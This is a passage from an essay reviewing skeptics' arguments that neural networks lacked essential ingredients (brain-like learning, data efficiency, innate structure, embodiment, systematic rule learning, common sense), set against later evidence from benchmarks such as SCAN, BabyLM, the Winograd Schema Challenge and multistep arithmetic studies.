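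One objection from readers was that nuclear fusion is an equally fair analogy. The stars prove that fusion works, physicists identified the key variables early, and an optimist could have called the rest a matter of details. After some seventy years of research, fusion still does not supply commercial power. This is a good objection to the optimistic half of the essay, because it shows that a forecast of "a few years to work out the details" can be badly wrong. It doesn't affect the other half, because stars did not evolve and nobody inferred from their intricacy that fusion was hard. Kokotajlo himself called the precedent of flight weak evidence and wanted someone to study more cases.

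The other objection was that flight evolved at least four times (in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats) but human-level intelligence only once, so intelligence may be much harder to find. That is some evidence, and it weakens the analogy. But how often something evolves depends on whether every step toward it is an advantage. No animal has evolved wheels, for example, even though they are easy to make. Large brains have the disadvantage of using a lot of energy.

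Kokotajlo wrote that skeptics could make a good argument from a property that brains have and machines lack, but they must show that the property is probably necessary for the kind of AI in question and that researchers won't work it out fairly soon after networks reach the needed size and training. Skeptics usually showed only that brains have the property and that it matters to brains.

### Backpropagation

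In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. As a formula for the connection from unit i to unit j, with activities x:

Δw_ij = η · x_i · x_j

Everything in this rule is available at the synapse. Backpropagation uses a different one:

Δw_ij = −η · x_i · δ_j, where δ_j = f′(z_j) · Σ_k w_jk · δ_k

Here δ_j is unit j's contribution to the final error, z_j is its total input, and f′ is the slope of the function the unit applies to that input. The sum runs over the units k in the next layer. So the change to one connection depends on the strengths of later connections and on the errors beyond them. A computer can look these numbers up, but a brain would have to send them backwards, and neurons pass signals mainly in one direction. Researchers have proposed ways for brains to approximate the procedure, but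 nobody has shown that brains use it.

The most famous doubter was Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s. In September 2017 he told the news site Axios, "My view is throw it all away and start again." According to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), which carried an extract, he thought major progress in AI would probably require entirely new methods. Other scientists at the conference he was attending expected backpropagation to keep a central role, and they were right. The transformer, which Google researchers had published three months earlier, is the network design behind nearly all large language models, and it learns by backpropagation. Researchers have invented much since then, but they have not replaced backpropagation.

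Hinton changed his mind in stages. In the November 2020 interview *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he expected deep learning to be able to do everything, but only with more conceptual breakthroughs and a massive increase in scale. He still thought people did better with little data. In spring 2023, Hamilton (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that Hinton put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at a trillion connections or fewer, compared with the brain's 100 trillion. Yet he said it knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and suggested it might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people do.

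That October, on a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023), he said that for fifty years he had believed making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but that he no longer really did. He had also grown more doubtful that brains use backpropagation at all. In an AIhub interview, he said that if a stem cell can turn into an eyeball or a tooth, biology could surely build something that does backpropagation, but that the brain's algorithm was "probably not" backpropagation.

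Hinton's comparison shows that backpropagation packs a lot of knowledge into few connections, but not that it is the better algorithm overall, because brains and language models face nearly opposite problems. A thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so the brain has some 100,000 connections for every second of experience, whereas a large language model is trained on many words for each connection. An algorithm could be excellent at compressing large amounts of data but poor at learning from limited experience. Still, the claim that progress required a learning rule closer to the brain's has proved wrong for every ability that language models now have.

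### Data

Marcus and Świechowski both criticized deep learning for needing so much data, and that need is beyond dispute. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The gap is wider for recent models. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three words to every four tokens, that is about 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times the child's 100 million.

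BabyLM is a yearly competition to close the gap. Since 2023, entrants have trained language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that some models trained on 100 million words or fewer were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion connections on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. But they fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks. Another paper at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children in grasping the unspoken rules of conversation, such as staying relevant.

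The smaller track is harder still. In 2026 the leading entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that ran the research itself, from reading the literature to designing and analyzing experiments. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compare two of its models with eight from other entrants, using the public leaderboard of 8 September:

| Test | Range of scores across the ten models | Score from guessing |
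|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 67 to 73 | 50 |
| Keeping track of objects as they move between boxes | 17 to 29 | about 20 |
| Everyday physical common sense (GlobalPIQA) | 36 to 41 | 37.5 |

The skeptics' warning about data has held, since these models learn a fair amount of grammar from 10 million words but almost nothing about how objects behave.

The inference that deep learning must therefore fall short has done much worse. Kokotajlo took data efficiency as his test case and tried to write the strongest version of the argument. In that version, transformative AI would have to do tasks such as running companies, designing chips and writing papers on AI theory. A slow learner would make serious mistakes in these jobs, and the world would change before it had enough experience. The problem would not be solved soon, since decades of work had failed to solve it and the trend suggested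 that even much bigger networks would remain less efficient than people. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had not verified its premises, and he suspected that in 1895 someone could have made an equally plausible argument against flying machines based on the energy efficiency of birds.

The premise that machines must learn and work the way brains do looks weaker now than it did in 2021. Language models still need far more data than a child does, yet they write software and do research, including Qiushi Engine's research on data efficiency. They could manage without a child's efficiency because so much text was available. On the CBMM panel, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the internet to the coal and oil that fueled the Industrial Revolution. People had created it for other reasons, and progress would have been far harder without it. The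 skeptics' argument therefore still has force for work that leaves few records.

Hinton objected to the comparison with children on other grounds. He told the panel that people had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network. A trained language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and he argued that the difference in efficiency between the undergraduate and a trained model is much smaller. This is a fair point about how the models perform in use, but a network needs a great deal of training data before it can learn this quickly. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that their small data sets do not allow robust learning from examples in a prompt. They cite evidence that the circuits such learning depends on form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the text in the larger BabyLM track.

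Research has also made some progress on the problem. Nine months after Kokotajlo's essay, a team from Tsinghua University and Berkeley published EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from two hours of play each. On the median game it scored slightly higher than a human tester with about as much practice.

### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses some 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and drew 1,400 watts, counting cooling and the rest of the server, the training used around 490 million kilowatt-hours, about 90,000 times as much as the brain. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but even half of it would be about 45,000 times the brain's use.

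Answering a prompt takes far less energy than training a model. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. Long programming jobs use much more, but a developer trains a model only once and can then run any number of copies, whereas every child has to learn from scratch.

Hinton told the panel that these systems are probably a better form of intelligence that "couldn't evolve because it's so energy-intensive". Whether or not they are better, this explanation fits Kokotajlo's argument. An animal could not eat enough to supply that much energy, but a company can buy the electricity. Aircraft also use energy less efficiently than birds do. Electricity is a large expense, but so far the need for energy has not put any particular ability out of reach.

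### Innate structure

In late 2017 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go "without human knowledge", starting as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed this. He described cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Marcus's letters stand for innate algorithms (a), innate ways of representing things (r), innate knowledge (k), and experience (e). A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. Marcus was right that AlphaGo Zero had plenty of all three. Its programmers had supplied the rules of Go, the layout of the board and its symmetries, a procedure for searching through trees of possible moves, and convolution, a wiring pattern that lets a network recognize the same shape anywhere in an image or on a board.

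Marcus then argued that AI in general needs more built-in structure. In a debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, he had proposed ten candidates, including representations of objects, operations over variables, causality, and translational invariance, which convolution provides. LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus called this an open empirical question but thought different tasks would probably have their own innate requirements, such as tree search for board games and operations on syntactic trees for understanding language.

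Marcus's argument about language has failed. Large language models handle complicated sentences very well without built-in syntactic trees. Marcus also expected that a system able to play both Atari and board games would need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier systems had. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and also learned 57 Atari games. It kept the tree search, but its only built-in rules were a list of the moves available in the current position. In 2024 DeepMind trained a transformer to play blitz chess at grandmaster level without any search. Its training examples came from a conventional chess program that does search, so Marcus could claim some support, though the trained network plays without that program's help.

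The clearest evidence on how structure and experience trade off comes from vision. In 2020 a team at Google led by Alexey Dosovitskiy tested transformers that lacked most of the built-in invariance of convolutional networks. When trained on about 1.3 million images, the transformers scored a few percentage points lower than convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the convolutional networks, which in Marcus's formula means that a larger e made up for a smaller r.

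The lack of innate structure and the need for so much data seem to be parts of the same problem. The 2025 BabyLM results also suggest this, since the best entries succeeded mainly by changing the network's design or its training objective. Marcus reasonably worried that without innate knowledge, every AI system would have to repeat a large part of evolution's work. Pre-training does in effect repeat some of that work, at enormous expense, but everyone who uses the model shares the result.

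His related concern, that deep learning doesn't combine well with prior knowledge such as the laws of physics, has partly held up. Anyone can now state a law in a prompt, and the model's training data probably included textbooks that explain it. But developers still can't guarantee that the network will apply the law every time.

### A body

On the CBMM panel, Pietro Perona, who studies computer vision at Caltech, said that at least part of what people know how to do must come from having a body. He argued that this was especially true of learning what causes what, which requires a system to intervene in the world. He said no machine in 2023 came close to even "a lousy biologist" at planning an experiment and interpreting the results. Hassabis replied that five years earlier he too might have looked to bodies or simulations to connect a system's concepts to the real world, but "it just turns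 out, there is this other way to do it". He suspected that some of the connection comes from human feedback, because the people who rate a model's answers have bodies.

Perona was probably right about the machines of 2023, but a machine doesn't need a body to intervene. Qiushi Engine changed the training of language models, measured what happened and revised its hypotheses, all inside a computer. Planning experiments clearly didn't require a body, though this doesn't mean Qiushi Engine could do a biologist's work, and a laboratory bench is harder to automate than a training script.

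Giving small language models some of a child's sensory experience has not helped much so far. BabyLM had a track for models that learn from pictures as well as words, and another for models that learn by interacting with a teacher. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry with pictures beat the organizers' baselines, and no interactive entry beat the best models trained on text alone. This is weak evidence against the value of a body. The 2025 picture track had only one entrant, the organizers suspect that the image data they supplied held it back, and learning from captioned photographs is very different from handling objects. Physical experience may matter much more for robots and driverless cars, which have to move around in the world.

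## Could neural networks learn rules and combine them without built-in symbols?

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". In 1988, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, used this fact to argue against neural networks. Most later versions of the missing-ingredient argument descend from theirs. They called the property systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences brings with it the ability to understand others built from the same parts. A tourist who memorizes one sentence from a phrase book, by contrast, may have no idea how to say the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic too, and that the only good explanation is that thoughts have parts. In their account, a mind with symbols for John, the girl and loving, and rules for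 combining them, can build both thoughts.

The networks of the 1980s seemed unable to represent how the parts of a thought fit together. If a network represents "John loves Mary" by switching on three units, one for John as the one who acts, one for loving, and one for Mary as the one acted on, then it can add "Bill hates Sally" by switching on three more. The same six units would also be on for "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". Giving every complete thought its own unit avoids the confusion but takes about as many units as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could solve the problem by implementing a symbol system, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do, but they didn't count that as an alternative to symbols.

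Marcus shifted the argument from representation to learning. In his 2018 Nautilus essay *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, he explained symbol manipulation with the equation x = y + 2. Here y is a variable, and giving it a particular value, such as 5, is what he calls binding. Adding 2 is an operation that works for every value, including ones nobody has tried. He then restated his 1998 argument that people freely extend rules to new instances, but networks without symbolic machinery can't, because they can't generalize beyond their training examples.

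The claim that networks can't do rules could mean that no setting of the connections would represent a rule, that training never finds such a setting, or that a network learns the rule but applies it unreliably when the problem is long. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued mainly about what networks can represent, and Marcus about what they can learn. Most of the evidence that skeptics have cited since 2023 is about reliability.

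### Why the network returned 14 for 15

Marcus's main evidence was a small network that learned to copy even binary numbers and then returned 14 for 15. Even binary numbers end in 0, so training set the last output unit to stay off. The last input unit was also always off during training. Backpropagation changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, so the connections from that input unit kept their random starting values. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) gave further examples, such as an output of 1000 for an input of 1001, and wrote that adding layers or making them larger did not help.

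The network could have represented the rule. If each output unit had a strong connection from the matching input unit and from no other, the network would copy any number. Training didn't produce those connections. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) reports the same pattern with ordinary numbers. Networks that had learned to return numbers between −5 and 5 made severe errors when tested on the wider range of −20 to 20, though many of the designs could in theory have represented the rule.

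A network that connects every input to every unit in the next layer has no built-in bias toward copying. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that, for such a network, copying is just one of many ways to pair inputs with outputs. Scrambling the order of the output digits would make the task no harder for the network but much harder for people, because they know that the last digit is the same kind of thing as the others, and this information isn't built into the network.

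Something much simpler than a symbol system can supply that knowledge. In *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018), a convolutional network trained on Marcus's task with even numbers copied odd ones correctly. Such a network applies one small set of connection strengths at every position, so whatever it learned about the first digit also applied to the last. The way the inputs are encoded matters too. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) proves that standard networks cannot extend a rule about sameness to new items if each item has its own unit, but they partly can if items are patterns across shared units.

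So the experiment was sound, but Marcus drew too broad a conclusion from it. He could fairly answer that using the same connections at every position is a kind of innate structure. But that structure is very different from built-in variables and rules, and transformers also have it, since they process every word of a text with the same connections.

### Learning a word from its definition

Marcus invented the word "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21, to illustrate what people can do with variables. After hearing this definition once, you can work out whether you or your best friend has a schmister. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions from verbal definitions. In February 2020 he added that no current system could use the precise information found in a dictionary definition.

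Three months later OpenAI described its model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). In one informal test, the researchers gave it the definition of a made-up word, such as "Gigamuru", and asked for a sentence using it. The prompt also contained one to five examples with other words. Using a word in a sentence is easier than drawing inferences from its definition, but current language models do both. If you tell one that Ana is 14 and that her only sibling, Ben, is 9, it will conclude that Ben has a schmister and Ana does not.

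This is in-context learning, or picking up a task or concept from the prompt alone. As the model reads, its connection strengths stay fixed and only the network's activity changes. At each word, a transformer computes how much to draw on every earlier word, a step called attention, so its representation of "schmister" can include information from the definition. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic traced a simple case in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They found parts of the network that locate an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it, even in random sequences. Training had produced a copying operation that works for almost any item, which is close to what Marcus's small network had failed to learn. His statements were accurate about the systems he knew, but he was wrong to infer that deep learning would need an added mechanism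 for definitions.

### Jump, walk and turn left

Systematicity needed a cleaner test than invented family words, and Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, supplied one. Their data set, SCAN, has 20,910 commands in simple English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example:

"jump opposite left and walk thrice" → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

They trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. These networks read a sentence one word at a time and were then a standard design for language. When the test commands were a random fifth of the total, the best network got 99.8% right. Training on only 4% of the commands was enough to get about 93% right. But when the networks were trained on commands that take up to 22 actions and tested on commands that take 24 or more, the best score was 20.8%.

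Another test came closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. In training, the networks saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, but "jump" only by itself. When tested on combined commands such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right. The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3%, because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to commands like "walk left", so the networks had already seen how it fits among other actions. Adding 32 combinations with "jump" to the training raised the score to 88.4%. The networks could generalize, but they needed many examples of a pattern that people would pick up as a rule.

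The length test was harder than it looks. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of the test's commands contain a phrase such as "walk around left thrice", which never appeared in training because it takes 24 actions on its own. Still, the networks had seen all these words in other phrases, and someone who had learned what each word does would have passed.

Marcus cited SCAN to support his concern about hierarchical structure, and in 2018 it was good evidence. By 2022 a language model could pass even the length test. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used a version of GPT-3 that they did not train on SCAN. Their prompts contained 8 examples of how to break a command into smaller ones and 14 of how to translate commands into actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large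 Language Models* (2022) gives an example. The command "look around right thrice and walk twice" breaks down into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model solves these in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next. Accuracy on the length test was 99.7%, compared with 16.2% when the prompt had the same 14 translation examples but no decomposition.

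The skeptics were partly right here, because people had worked out how to break the commands down, and the examples covered the meaning of every kind of command. The model also wrote "LOOK" * 2 and left a script to expand it into two LOOKs, though with a few examples the model could do that step almost perfectly too. The model may have seen SCAN in its pre-training data, but if it had memorized the answers, it should also have done well with ordinary prompts. The experiment shows that a network can follow a rule well beyond the lengths in its examples, but not whether the model would have found the procedure alone.

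In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni answered Fodor and Pylyshyn more directly. They trained a small, standard transformer on 100,000 tiny language puzzles, each with its own words and rules, to give it practice combining unfamiliar words. They then gave the network and 25 people a new puzzle. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "repeat three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. After 14 examples, people interpreted new phrases correctly 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. The network also made similar mistakes to people, partly because its training included human-like errors.

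| SCAN test | Best recurrent networks (2017) | Zhou and colleagues (2022) | Lake and Baroni (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 99.8% | at least 99% | 99.98% |
| "Jump" seen only alone | 1.2% | at least 99% | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8% | 99.7% | 0% |

Lake and Baroni concluded that this kind of practice helps only when a new puzzle resembles the practice puzzles, and they considered it an open question whether GPT-4 was systematic. But a standard network with no added symbolic machinery had passed the "jump" test, so the 2017 failure came from how the networks were built and trained, not from a general inability of networks to combine parts. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* similarly reports that practice on many tasks let a network handle combinations of colors and animals that were missing from its examples. Pre-training may provide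 some of the same practice, since ordinary writing constantly introduces new names and terms and then uses them.

Marcus's concern about hierarchy has failed as a forecast. He doubted that systems treating a sentence as a flat list could represent the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary". Language models now routinely handle such differences.

### A bet about a fox wearing lipstick

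Image generators had a version of the same problem. In 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when prompted for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. It produced the right parts but mixed up which belonged to which, much like the network with six units for John, Mary, Bill and Sally.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a $100 bet he made on this in June 2022. He had predicted that slightly better language models would fix most such errors. A reader called Vitor replied that truly solving the problem "seems AI-complete to me", meaning it would take something like human-level AI. They agreed on five prompts, including the fox prompt and one for a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder. The best image generator of June 2025 would get ten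 tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five, at least one picture was right in every detail, a standard by which DALL-E 2 had scored zero.

Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had already done it. Readers objected, and the staff of Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, judged the pictures. They accepted only one of the five scenes. The bell was not clearly on the llama's tail, and a basketball that should have been red was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024, Surge AI gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT's image generator got all five right on the first try, and Gwern, the judge both sides had agreed on, confirmed that Alexander had won.

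In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had strong grounds for claiming he had won the bet, but not that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander himself had shown that the 2025 system got a harder prompt wrong, one with a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven holding a key. So composing scenes of the size used in the bet did not need a new kind of AI, and better systems have since handled larger ones. In April 2026 Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, posted a picture that ChatGPT Images 2.0 had made of a horse riding an astronaut, who was riding a pelican, which was riding a bicycle. One picture is only an anecdote, but DALL-E 2 would have scrambled a scene like this.

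### Long problems

The skeptics' best evidence from the era of large language models concerns problems with many steps. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, up to three digits by three or four digits by two. It became almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of a calculation to pieces they had seen before, without learning the procedure. The partly correct answers fit this explanation. For instance, models learned the shortcut of working out a product's last digit from only the last digits of the two numbers.

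They also argued that errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the chance of getting all n steps right is

P(all correct) = pⁿ

A model with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. This compounding of errors is a good explanation of why GPT-4 failed, but it also means that small gains in accuracy per step make much longer problems possible. The calculation doesn't apply to a model that checks its work.

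Later models multiply much more accurately when they can write out their working. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any working, but even the best still can't solve five-digit ones that way. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 got 97.8% of a set of multiplications right to 15 significant digits when it could reason at length, and 14.2% when it could barely reason. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 42.2% at its best, so the ability was not universal in 2025.

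Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a very similar comparison about people, who lose track of very long sentences but often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. They inferred that people know the rules but run short of memory and attention. They also held that networks could not have an expandable memory, but the steps a reasoning model writes out are something close to one. By their standard, the jump from 14% to 98% suggests that GPT-5 had learned the rule but lacked room to apply it.

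Even so, applying a simple rule to long inputs remained hard for models. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5, on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits and writing just the answer. Every model except one that could run computer code became less accurate as the numbers grew. Most made errors at only 20 digits, a length schoolchildren can manage with pencil and paper if they work slowly.

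In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple tested a different weakness. Changing the names and numbers in grade-school word problems lowered models' scores somewhat. The researchers then added irrelevant remarks. One problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average, and models subtracted those five. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%, though OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost much less. The researchers saw no sign of genuine logical reasoning and suspected that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data. The results are good evidence that the models were unreliable, but the copying explanation is hard to reconcile with later models proving new theorems.

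The best-known of these studies is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 and 10 take 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm barely helped.

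Alex Lawsen, in a reply that listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author, objected that writing out every move for a large tower would exceed the models' output limits. When he asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models wrote it. He also pointed out that some of the other puzzles, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution, yet models were marked wrong for failing to solve them. Lawsen later explained that the reply began as a joke and contained mistakes, but that the unsolvable puzzles were a real error in the test. These objections don't explain all the failures. The moves for 10 disks fit within the limits, and one model failed a solvable river puzzle that takes 11 moves. The programs suggest that the models had learned the rule for the tower but failed to apply it a thousand times in a row.

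### What is inside the network?

An experiment on counting shows most clearly what remains wrong. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. Every model whose limit they could measure counted correctly up to some length and then abruptly failed. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Even copying the string, Marcus's old task, failed after a few hundred items in the two models they tried.

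Written reasoning didn't help the typical model here, though it used 224 times as much output. Dai and Fan suggest that identical items offer no landmarks, so a model can't match a note to a place in the list. On tasks with a running value that can be named and written down, such as following a chain of pointers, three models they tested handled loads up to several times their counting limits. One leading model counted to 89 with commas between the items but only to 19 with section signs (§), a change that would not affect a counter in an ordinary program. Marcus's concern about transfer has therefore partly held. Models now apply what they know to new words and new combinations, but an unfamiliar length or format can still cause errors.

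Dai and Fan also looked inside six models whose connection strengths are public. Up to the limit, they could read the running count from the network's activity at every depth they examined. Beyond it, the early layers still carried a weaker signal of the count, but the last layers did not turn it into the right answer. When they replaced the activity for the last few items with activity from a different string, the network carried forward the other string's count. The same replacement worked on an object-tracking task. These networks had therefore learned to keep and update a value, which is much of what a variable does.

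Others have found something like binding. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models statements such as "Alice lives in the capital of France" and "Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." The models attached matching internal tags to each person and the right country. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags, the models' answers placed Alice in Bangkok. These tags, which nobody designed, solve the problem of representing who loves whom that Fodor and Pylyshyn posed in 1988.

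If such tags and counts qualify as symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that networks succeeded by implementing a symbol system, which they always accepted was possible, and their theory of the human mind may survive. Marcus likewise guessed that parts of any general intelligence would map onto symbol manipulation. But the missing-ingredient argument also depends on the premise that deep learning won't learn this machinery, and that premise has turned out to be false. The learned machinery is still a poor copy of a computer's variables, which hold 628 as easily as 50.

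## Could neural networks learn common sense and causal reasoning from data?

In 2018, Marcus wrote that common-sense problems "essentially lie outside the scope" of what deep learning suits. He asked, for example, whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. He saw them as a sign that AI would need entirely different sorts of tools in addition to deep learning.

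He argued in part that deep learning worked on problems that came with a tidy set of labelled examples, and that problems in everyday life don't. He asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and wrote, "No training set will tell us that." This was fair about the training sets of the time. But people have written a great deal about bicycles, carrots and shirts, and language models train on much of it. Current models answer all these questions correctly, though nobody gave them a separate store of common-sense facts. It is harder to say whether that amounts to common sense, and skeptics had designed a test to find out.

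### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history. In the best-known item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the machine has to pick what "it" refers to. If "large" becomes "small", the answer switches from the trophy to the suitcase, so shortcuts such as choosing the nearest noun get one version right and the other wrong. The test uses one version of each pair, chosen at random, so guessing scores 50%. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a machine could solve by simple word association, such as a racecar passing a bus because "it" was going so fast.

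The only formal contest took place in 2016, and none of the six entries did much better than chance. The table gives later results on the standard collection of 273 sentences.

| Year | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry, on 60 similar pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | Rule-based system that hunts for relevant knowledge | 57% |
| 2018 | Language models built for the task | 64% |
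| 2019 | GPT-2 | 71% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on many similar problems | 90% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88% |

People usually score between 90% and 96% on collections like this one. The logic-based systems struggled mainly because it was hard to supply them with knowledge. One algorithm solved 84% of the sentences when people processed the input and supplied the background facts by hand, but fewer than half when a program processed the sentences. Memorization probably explains little of GPT-3's score. OpenAI found 132 of the items in the model's training data, in a different format, but GPT-3 scored less than three points lower on the items that showed no overlap.

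Several people behind the challenge, including Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the items, helped assess its defeat. They had expected that a machine able to pass would have a reasonable amount of common sense, but concluded that passing did not show this. They also said it had been a mistake to assume that resolving pronouns requires common sense just because people seem to use it for that. The tests that are easiest to mark are often the least conclusive, and the items in this one left out whole areas of common sense, such as reasoning about what other people know.

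They had some good evidence for this, though it can look like moving the goalposts. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem. Yanai Elazar and colleagues later found that stricter scoring and cleaner test items lowered models' results significantly, although they studied models trained specifically for the task. Still, if a machine can resolve the pronouns without common sense, the years of failure did not show that deep learning needed built-in common sense to do it.

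Kocijan and colleagues also suggested better tests, such as asking a machine to read a long document and answer free-form questions in its own words, or to carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both routinely, so beating the original test looks less like a trick than it did in 2022.

Marcus had a similar concern about open-ended inference, which has proved wrong as a forecast. In 2018 no deep learning system came near human accuracy at drawing conclusions that a text only implies, such as a character's intentions. By 2023 GPT-4 matched people on a standard test of discourse comprehension that includes such conclusions.

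### Cookies, grape juice and a bathing suit

Marcus also wrote his own questions, giving GPT-2 the start of a sentence to continue. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he reported that GPT-2 gave a total of 24 cookies when there was one on each of four plates, and five trophies when one was added to two. It scored about 20.6% on his pilot benchmark. He concluded that the idea of getting intelligence from experience, with hardly any innate structure, had received "every advantage in the world" and had so far failed. He thought it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

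GPT-3 came out a few months later. *Is GPT 3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-3 handled the same examples well when the prompt posed them as questions to the physicist Stephen Hawking. The framing may matter because GPT-2 and GPT-3 continue text. A half-finished sentence about cookies could belong to a joke, while a question to a famous physicist probably calls for a correct answer.

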